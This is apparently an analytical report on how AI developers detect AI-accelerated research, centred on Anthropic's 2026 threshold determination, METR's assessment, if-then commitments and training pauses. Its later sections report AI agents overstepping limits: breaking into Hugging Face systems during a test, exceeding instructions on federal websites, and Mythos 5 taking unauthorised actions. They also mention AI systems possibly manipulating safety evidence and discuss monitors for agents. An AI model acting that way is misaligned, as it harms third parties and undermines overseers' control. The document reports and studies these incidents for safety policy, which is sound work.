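A change in which company leads can also be mistaken for faster growth across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, and nostalgebraist points out that each then took the lead. Someone who mistook these for two doublings of the industry's pace would expect growth at four times the original rate, which nobody has observed. Running the same test on each company's models separately guards against this mistake.

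### Watching one danger at a time

General indices can also hide an important speed-up. Most capability thresholds concern a single danger, such as cyberattack, and faster growth in one area may barely change an average. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten areas that have been growing at the same rate. If the growth rate of cyber skills triples while the other nine continue as before, the index grows only 20% faster.

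If a separate cyber series had the same noise and baseline as the invented monthly series, it would pass two standard errors after four months. An index averaging ten areas with independent errors would have about a third of the noise, but would still take eight months to pass two standard errors. By then, cyber ability would have doubled six times instead of the expected two.

A developer with thresholds for several dangers needs a separate series of measurements for each, ideally from tasks closely related to that danger. For example, a mathematics benchmark is a poor substitute for a set of hacking tasks.

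More series also bring more false alarms. If a developer tests ten series and each has a 2% chance of passing two standard errors by luck, at least one will do so in nearly one in five rounds. With running sums and a limit of one doubling, ten independent series would together give a false alarm about every four months, and the staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. With a limit of two doublings, false alarms would come nearly three years apart, and a series whose growth rate had doubled would typically set off its alarm only one month later than with the lower limit.

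## Deciding whether AI is speeding up AI research: Anthropic in 2026

Once a developer knows that growth has sped up, it needs to find out why, because two speed-ups that look the same today can turn out very differently. Suppose a company's effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from more computing and threefold from better methods. To double that pace with chips alone, the company would have to increase its computing 27-fold a year. If a training run cost $1 billion now, the run two years later would cost $729 billion at constant chip prices, so the company would soon run out of money to keep growing that fast.

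A speed-up from AI doing research has no such obvious end, because each model helps to build the next. But the easiest improvements get used up first, so each new one takes more work to find. Suppose capability first doubles in six months. Ten doublings would take 27 months if each took 20% less time than the one before, but 13 years if each took 20% more. After the first three doublings, though, the two cases are only about seven months apart. A developer that waits until the growth curve shows which case it is in could lose most of its lead time, so it has to look at how the research is being done.

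### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Under version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research even if its models could not replace its research staff. Two conditions then have to hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The pace must also be double the fastest it has observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models.
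- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of this doubling, so that if the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Double the rate means squaring the yearly growth factor, from 9-fold to 81-fold in Anthropic's example.

The October 2024 version also required two years of progress in one, but from a different baseline than the 2026 version. Anthropic used the average growth in effective compute from 2018 to 2024, which it put at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35 = 1,225). A company whose normal growth was ninefold would have had to progress more than three times as fast as usual to reach it, rather than twice as fast. The ninefold figure is only an example, so it doesn't show how far Anthropic lowered the threshold in practice.

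The new baseline makes sense because an average that goes back to 2018 includes years when companies had so little computing that they could multiply it cheaply. Comparing today's pace with that period could hide a real acceleration. Version 3.4 also refers to aggregate capabilities instead of effective compute, which lets Anthropic count gains from reinforcement learning more easily.

The first condition is stricter than the second. It requires the pace of progress to double, while the second only requires evidence that makes AI's role plausible. Anthropic can also meet the first condition with a forecast. This makes the threshold more useful as a warning, since a company that waited for a full year of doubled progress would by then have used up two years of its safety buffer. But relying on a forecast also makes the conclusion harder for outsiders to check.

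### From a bend in the index to a determination

Anthropic measures its pace with a slope ratio. It fits one line to the older scores on its capability index and another to the newer ones, then divides the newer slope by the older. The earlier slope was 13.6 points a year, so a ratio of 2 would mean a newer slope of 27.2 points a year.

The estimates rose during the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, the ratio was at least 1.5 in the late September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is the document on testing and safety that Anthropic publishes with a new model). It was about 1.7 in the card for a smaller Haiku model, and about 1.9 once METR added models that Anthropic had not released. Each new estimate added a few points to the same series, so the three are not separate confirmations.

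Anthropic had already come close to a factor of 2 in August. Its *Risk Report* that month covered an internal model, Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research but was not broadly slowing development.

In its published version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators put the acceleration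 at 1.97.

Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The public sentence was therefore accurate but misleading, because readers would naturally take "not yet" to mean that the pace was still clearly below 2. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative. This fits METR's view that the July models may already have crossed the early warning threshold.

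Anthropic's next *System Card* (2026), published on September 1 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, showed little sign of this. It described the model's ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends". That would be reassuring if the trend were steady, but a model can match an accelerating trend and still bring the threshold closer.

METR was already conducting a much closer examination. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and whether AI was the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the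 data.

METR dated each internal model from the day most of Anthropic's employees could use it. This puts released and unreleased models on one timeline and avoids the distortion caused by holding some models back longer than others. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

The results came out on November 5. Overall, most of the METR team estimated that the rate had about doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. On Anthropic's index alone, the slope ratio was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

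That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The newest models' positions on an index depend on their results on the hardest tasks, so an assumption that puts the hard tasks further apart in difficulty also puts the newest models further apart and makes recent progress look faster.

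The ratio also depends on which companies are counted, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, exaggerating its later growth, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether to measure its own pace or the whole industry's, and on these figures that choice could determine whether progress is anywhere near double.

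The unreleased models provide the strongest argument for a lasting change. Mowshowitz argues that their scores keep climbing at the faster rate after the first Mythos model, so a single jump at that model can explain the data only if one excludes the unreleased models.

Readers can't check much of the remaining evidence. METR published its main conclusions freely, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is credible, because an account of exactly how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to its rivals. But it also means that the public is likely to see less of the evidence when the acceleration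 is greater.

The estimate surprised many people who follow the subject. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

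Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's assessment. The week METR published its findings, the company stated in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On November 6, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

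In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this determination, as quoted by Zinner, on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from its current models.

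Zinner points out that both findings can be true, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. A growth rate can only be measured across a series of models. Outside tests of Mythos 5.2 fit this reading. Based on observations made in September, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

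Mowshowitz (2026) rejected the distinction in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, heading the passage on the system card's finding "We Are Being Gaslit Here". The complaint is partly fair. Someone who read only the system card on November 9 would have got the opposite impression from someone who read the prospectus the next day. When a threshold covers both a model's abilities and the company's pace, each system card should report on both.

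### Separating AI from other causes

Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI caused the doubling, and a slope ratio can't show that. METR looked at the other things that could have sped up progress.

Training compute was the easiest to check, because a company records how much it uses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This is believable even without the redacted figures. If compute growth had risen from threefold to fivefold a year while methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year instead of ninefold, making the line on a logarithmic chart only 1.23 times as steep. To double the slope, compute alone would have had to grow about 27-fold a year, which anyone with access to the records would have noticed.

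Hiring is harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. A company can count its new staff, but it can't easily tell how much they add, since they need training and compete with their colleagues for computing time. They also arrived while the AI tools were improving, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Staff can estimate AI's contribution directly in surveys, but people judge it badly. In informal Slack polls using emoji votes, Anthropic's employees reported on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had also criticised the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and had found that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no".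 METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but based this conclusion on other evidence. It also noted that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research long before automating all of it.

Even an honest and careful answer about how much AI speeds up work can overstate its benefit. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. If AI now lets someone run such an experiment in two hours, the benefit is smaller than the time saved, because the experiment wasn't worth a day's work. For this reason, in a separate survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more value they produced with AI tools, as well as how they used them.

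Counting automated work avoids relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Lines merged per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb. By the second quarter of 2026, contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in those years.

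METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding tools alone more than double a researcher's total output. A common formula gives roughly this result. If code has a weight of one third in research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. The argument depends mostly on the assumption about quality. AI models may write longer code than people do for the same job, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

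A controlled experiment is in principle the best way to isolate AI's effect. METR has run studies comparing how long software developers take on some tasks with AI and on others without it. But this method is getting harder to use as the tools improve. In an update on its second study, METR (2026) reported that it was systematically missing the tasks where developers expected AI to help most, and some of the developers who used AI most. Lower pay may have contributed to this, since METR paid $50 an hour in the second study and $150 in the first. Its estimate of the gain was therefore probably too low. Surveys, by contrast, can overstate the gain, so the true figure may be far from both estimates.

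METR estimated that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps about 80%. It called the figure subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. The cause of a speed-up can change while the rate of progress stays the same, so a developer that has traced an acceleration to hiring or a new training method needs to keep checking whether that explanation still holds.

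The 80% figure affects whether Anthropic meets the threshold, because the policy requires the pace of progress to be double both what it was before and what it would be without AI. If the old rate was 1, the current rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now run at 1.2. The current pace would then be double the old one but only about 1.7 times the pace without AI. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to meet both requirements.

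The historical comparison is also uncertain. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest progress over an extended period without significant help from AI. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, so a stricter baseline could bring the ratio below 1.9.

Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold is reasonable, but it relies on the historical comparison and on a central estimate close to 2, and METR's public figures don't establish it. Those figures do help explain why Anthropic based its determination on models it expected to build. A company that expects the pace to keep rising can meet the first condition before its measurements do, and waiting for those measurements would be unwise when the lead time is only months.

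### Why faster work brings a smaller gain in progress

The polls suggested that staff worked 12 times as fast, while METR found that models improved only twice as fast. These figures can both be correct because better models depend on other things besides researchers' work.

Overall progress comes from both training compute and better methods. In Anthropic's example, the 9-fold baseline is 3-fold growth in compute times a 3-fold gain in efficiency. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, 81-fold growth requires a 27-fold gain in efficiency. That is 3 × 3 × 3, so researchers would have to make three years of improvements in one. If better methods had supplied two thirds of the original progress, they would need to come 2.5 times as fast rather than three.

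Finding those improvements takes experiments as well as labour. A researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour still has to wait for chips to run it. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing matter equally:

speed of finding better methods = √(labour × experimental computing)

With experimental computing unchanged, researchers have to work nine times as fast to find better methods three times as fast. If compute and methods each supply half of normal progress, then

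speed of overall progress = (1 + √labour speed-up) ÷ 2

| Speed-up in researchers' work | Speed-up in finding better methods | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Improvements also get harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner, so researchers have to keep speeding up just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimated speed-up that staff need today to about tenfold, with a wide margin of error.

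Making researchers ten times as fast speeds up research much more than employing ten times as many, because people get in each other's way and some work has to happen in sequence. Cotra compares the tenfold speedup to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that work done four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, compared with 1.5 in the table. It guesses that Anthropic's staff were working only about 1.55 times as fast, which would hardly affect overall progress. A confirmed fourfold gain, it says, would shorten the expected wait for automated coding from about four years to 1.3.

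Cotra notes that the tenfold figure matches the staff polls surprisingly well. The match is weaker support than it appears, because a wide range of poll results could have seemed to agree with the model. If labour counted for two thirds of research and computing for one third, tripling the speed of discovery would take a labour speed-up of about 5, and if the weights were reversed it would take 27. The calculation is more useful for checking claims about productivity. A company that reports doubling its engineers' output has probably sped up its overall progress by about a fifth.

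### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

Brinsa reads METR's account as showing that AI has so far mainly helped people do research, though staff also told METR about early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. In September, Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers and engineers. But models can speed up people's research a good deal without matching their abilities.

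Suppose a project takes ten days: two to think of an idea, six to write the code and two to run the experiment. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 days, and the team completes projects 2.2 times as fast even though people still come up with all the ideas.

Faster coding alone, however, could never make the team more than 2.5 times as fast, because even instant coding would leave four days of other work. If AI can't shorten that other work, the acceleration could level off not far above today's pace. Cotra warns that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require AI to speed up nearly every part of research, including the search for new ideas.

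Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered a shortage of good ideas or why it might have dismissed that possibility.

Anthropic could test this directly by giving its models a problem its researchers had solved without yet publishing the solution, so that the models would have to invent a solution instead of remembering one. Anthropic has the unpublished methods and the unreleased models. If the models' solutions came close to its researchers' best recent ideas, the case for expecting still faster progress would be much stronger.

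## Deciding in advance what an alarm sets off

An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it, so safety policies usually pair a threshold with a response. This pair is an if-then commitment, in which the developer commits to a certain action if a model reaches a certain level or progress reaches a certain speed. The developer should choose the action before the alarm goes off, because afterwards it may have a nearly finished product and rivals close behind, and every week of discussion uses up lead time.

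### What a commitment has to settle

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI adopted an unusually complete rule for one narrow case, when an AI agent misbehaves during training or testing. If the company's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, even if they haven't confirmed a violation.

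*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described this pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, people have to carry it out. The rule therefore works only if the staff on duty at night can stop an expensive training run. OpenAI also had to build the monitoring first, and estimates that it uses about a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitors.

Commitments about capability are harder to write, because the evidence takes weeks to collect and often stays ambiguous. How much evidence a developer should require depends on what the response costs. If a precaution would prevent the harm completely, it is worth taking when

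chance that the model is dangerous × damage it would do > cost of the precaution

Suppose the damage would be $10 billion. A $5 million filter is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 0.05%, while a $500 million halt is worthwhile only if the chance is above 5%. These figures are invented, and a real developer would know the chance and the damage only very roughly. Still, the calculation shows why the same test result can justify a filter but not a halt. A good commitment is to start cheap, reversible measures on weak evidence and keep the expensive ones for stronger evidence.

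A halt also needs an end. If safeguards have to be ready when the model reaches the threshold, then

shortest sufficient halt = preparation time left − lead time left

In the earlier example with horizons doubling every two months, the developer began four months of work on safeguards just as its model reached the threshold, so it needed a four-month halt. If it had begun six weeks earlier, a halt of two and a half months would have been enough. The safeguards may be late, so a commitment should make the restart depend on evidence that they work rather than on a date. It should also give the decision to restart to someone who isn't responsible for the launch, which would help guard against pressure from the impatient managers Bostrom worried about.

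Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the company's directors. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if it relies heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, no outsider can use the policy to force Anthropic to stop.

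### Matching the response to the danger

The usual responses reduce different dangers, so a more drastic one can't always replace a milder one.

| Response | Danger it mainly reduces | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Misjudging what the model can do | All others, until someone acts on the results |
| Stronger security | Theft of the weights | Misuse by customers |
| Restricted release | Misuse by customers | Theft, and harm from use inside the company |
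| Limits on internal use | Sabotage by the model, and AI speeding up AI research | Theft, and misuse of models already released |
| Halt to training | More capable models | Harm from existing models, including gains from better tools |

Halting training would not have been enough in the January case if the model had improved only because engineers gave it better tools. Restricting a release hardly helps when the alarm concerns automated research, because the research happens inside the company.

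### What level alarms have set off

The first major test of an if-then commitment came on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model could. Its policy required showing that a model was safely below the threshold, so this uncertainty was enough to activate the safeguards.

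The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for help with such weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had been developing the classifiers for months, so it could release Opus 4 with the new protections instead of holding it back. The July 2026 policy still promises protections at least this strong. It also lists exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and continued attempts by staff to break them.

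OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as its first "High" model for biological and chemical risk, although it did not have definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first High model for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI released both with extra safeguards.

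In all three cases the company treated unclear evidence as a reason to act, as a commitment with the right burden of proof should make it do. But the safeguards were ready and the company could still launch its product, so the cases provide little evidence of what a company does when the response would prevent a launch.

In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical cyber threshold, so it paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. Eleven days later, many of the paused activities still hadn't resumed, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. This order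 is sensible because it lets work on safeguards continue while capabilities work waits.

In June 2026, Axios reports, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, called the release "deliberately more conservative". In August, the company had no plans to release the stronger Model 2. Holding a model back protects the public from misuse, but staff can still use it to build its successor.

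### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted training twice within three months, both times after its agents misbehaved. In July, agents in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they behaved as intended.

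OpenAI said that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made this work more urgent, along with the break-in and the Astra results. It gave no figure for the rate of progress and did not say that the rate had crossed a threshold.

The second halt began on September 25. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of several incidents from the summer, in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they posted publicly available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

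Four weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had restarted training after tightening security and barring internet access. These measures fit the incidents well but would do little about fast growth. OpenAI's framework contains a rate threshold for AI research, but the company did not invoke it. The September halt is therefore evidence that OpenAI will stop after something has gone wrong, but it is still unknown whether the company would stop because growth had accelerated.

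Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Some of the preparation had begun in April, when Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Nolan.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. The criticism is fair, because nobody outside the companies could have predicted when these pauses would start, what they would cover or what would end them. The summer pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its training for weeks. But both companies stopped at around the same time, so the pauses are weaker evidence of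 what a developer would lose by stopping alone.

### Why Anthropic made its pause depend on competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It withdrew that promise because of the collective action problem described earlier. It also argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

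Whether the argument works depends on how much the careful developer reduces its rival's risk by continuing to build models. Suppose a careless developer's model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careful developer's model adds an independent risk of 1%. If the careful developer stops, the total risk is 10%. If it continues, and its research and example reduce the rival's risk to 8%, the total falls to 8.9%. But if the rival's risk falls only to 9.5%, the total rises to 10.4%, and stopping would have been better. In this invented case, continuing has to lower the rival's risk by at least about 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. Continuing could also raise that risk by making the rival hurry.

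The policy requires Anthropic to publish part of this comparison. If the company judges that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk industry-wide, and justifies continuing partly by pointing to other developers, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what benefits continuing would bring.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets out the conditional promises that replaced the old promise. Most concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated research.

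| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
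| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case of a close competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, although its argument is about exactly that situation. It also makes none if it doesn't know how close or how careful its competitors are, and it expects that this will often be so. The promises to delay therefore apply when Anthropic is either well ahead or among equally careful companies, which makes a pause relatively safe commercially. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

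### What followed Anthropic's determination in November

When Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster progress, the policy did not require it to stop training. It required the company to carry out a set of plans:

- Complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by AI systems.
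- Test its models systematically for harmful tendencies, partly by examining their internal workings.
- Find weaknesses in its filters more effectively than all the participants in its public reward programmes together.
- Report on this work, subject to review by at least one independent expert party.

The logs address a risk that Anthropic described to investors. Zinner quotes the company's prospectus as warning that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI takes over more of the work. The prospectus also acknowledges that Anthropic had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. If an alarm comes that late, any response that takes months to build must already be in place.

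At least one of the planned safeguards was ready before the alarm. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own filters on October 6, five weeks before the determination and almost three months ahead of its target date. The company compared the system's results with those of its reward programmes for biological weapons filters. The roadmap goal did not cover every way of misusing a model.

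Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole at this threshold. A developer should make a strong argument that neither teams backed by leading states nor its own most privileged employees, including the chief executive, can use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one on their own. AI systems may by then have done much of the analysis behind this argument, so the developer has to consider that they could have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic uses these recommendations for its planning but doesn't promise to meet them alone.

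Another difficulty is that Anthropic based its determination on its pace and on future models, so it can have met the threshold without having a "highly capable" model. The first promise in the table also covers a model that Anthropic will imminently develop, but it requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, which would be hard to find while OpenAI's models are about as strong.

The policy also sets no deadline for responding to the determination. The next regular risk report could come as late as February 2027, six months after the last one. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow.

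Anthropic announced its next steps on November 30 in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The policy doesn't prescribe either measure. A six-week delay is useful if the safeguards are nearly finished. In the earlier example, where the safeguards were four months late, it would cover about a third of the gap.

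The third measure slows research directly: for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported that the wait could lengthen over time. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) called the offer inadequate almost beyond words. Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models would reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days.

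The true delay would probably be shorter, because older models can keep doing research during the wait. If research goes 20% faster with a new model than with the old one, 14 days of work with the old model equal 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait delays research by 2.3 days. Over six generations, the total delay would be 14 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the total would be 42 days.

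The rule would therefore do very little to slow development. It is more useful as time to test a model before the model helps build its successor. METR's preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 took ten working days, which is exactly what a 14-day wait provides. But the wait would have to be longer if the tests found a problem, and the rule as Amodei worded it sets a fixed time regardless of the results.

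### Whether a threshold that can change binds anyone

A threshold commits a company to very little if the company can rewrite it as its models approach it. The weakened commitments that Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 give this objection some support, and so does a change to Anthropic's research threshold. In April 2026, the threshold required progress at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, on a trend that "could lead" to even greater acceleration. From July 8, progress also had to be double the fastest sustained rate on record without such help, and further acceleration had to seem likely. Anything that meets the July wording would also meet the April wording, so the change can only have made the threshold harder to reach.

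The August risk report assessed models as of July 15, a week after the revision took effect. The public version said only that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private version and thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid an alarm. Comparing with the fastest earlier progress is a reasonable way to avoid mistaking a return to normal for a speed-up. But when a developer changes the wording with its models so close to the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it did so for that reason or to avoid an alarm.

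In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the harder version while it was selling shares to the public, which counts against the worst interpretation. But its duty to inform investors gave it a reason to be candid, and the declaration did not oblige it to stop training. It might have taken much longer to declare this under the old policy.

Anthropic's argument that other developers would not stop is a reason to change its planned response to reaching a threshold, but not to move the threshold. The company can say that it has reached a dangerous level and will continue because others would, and the public can then judge that decision. If it moves the threshold instead, people outside the company won't learn that there was a decision to make.

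Anthropic publishes every change to its policy, but this helps only partly because a new version can take effect the day it appears. A developer could promise to apply looser wording only to models whose training has not yet begun, and to keep reporting results against the old wording for a year. Corrections that make a threshold stricter could still apply at once. The developer could still loosen its policy, but the change would not apply to a model that was about to set off the alarm.

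## Setting limits shared by several developers and checking them from outside

A developer that never changed the wording of its thresholds would still have two problems. Its rivals may continue when it stops, and it decides for itself whether its models have crossed a threshold.

If only the leading company pauses and its nearest rival keeps up its pace, then

delay before anyone crosses the threshold = the shorter of the pause and the leader's head start

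A company that is two months ahead and pauses for six therefore delays the first dangerous model by only two months, and loses its lead. If every developer pauses at the same level, the delay is six months and no developer loses its position. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, similarly argues that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and that progress must slow so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

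Self-assessment is a problem even when a company is honest. The public learned how close Anthropic's private August estimate was to a factor of 2 only because METR had seen it.

### What the 2026 proposals would limit

Pachocki proposed in November that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements". They would commit not to cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. As Davidmanheim quotes the proposal, Pachocki also wants shared standards in place by the time anyone first uses these models, both for evaluating them and for trying to break the arguments that they are safe.

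Loss suits this purpose because Pachocki believes surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, whoever or whatever does the research. A limit on loss would apply equally to models built by people and by AI systems. But the proposal doesn't specify who would decide whether a company had met the milestone, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to judge its new monitor good enough.

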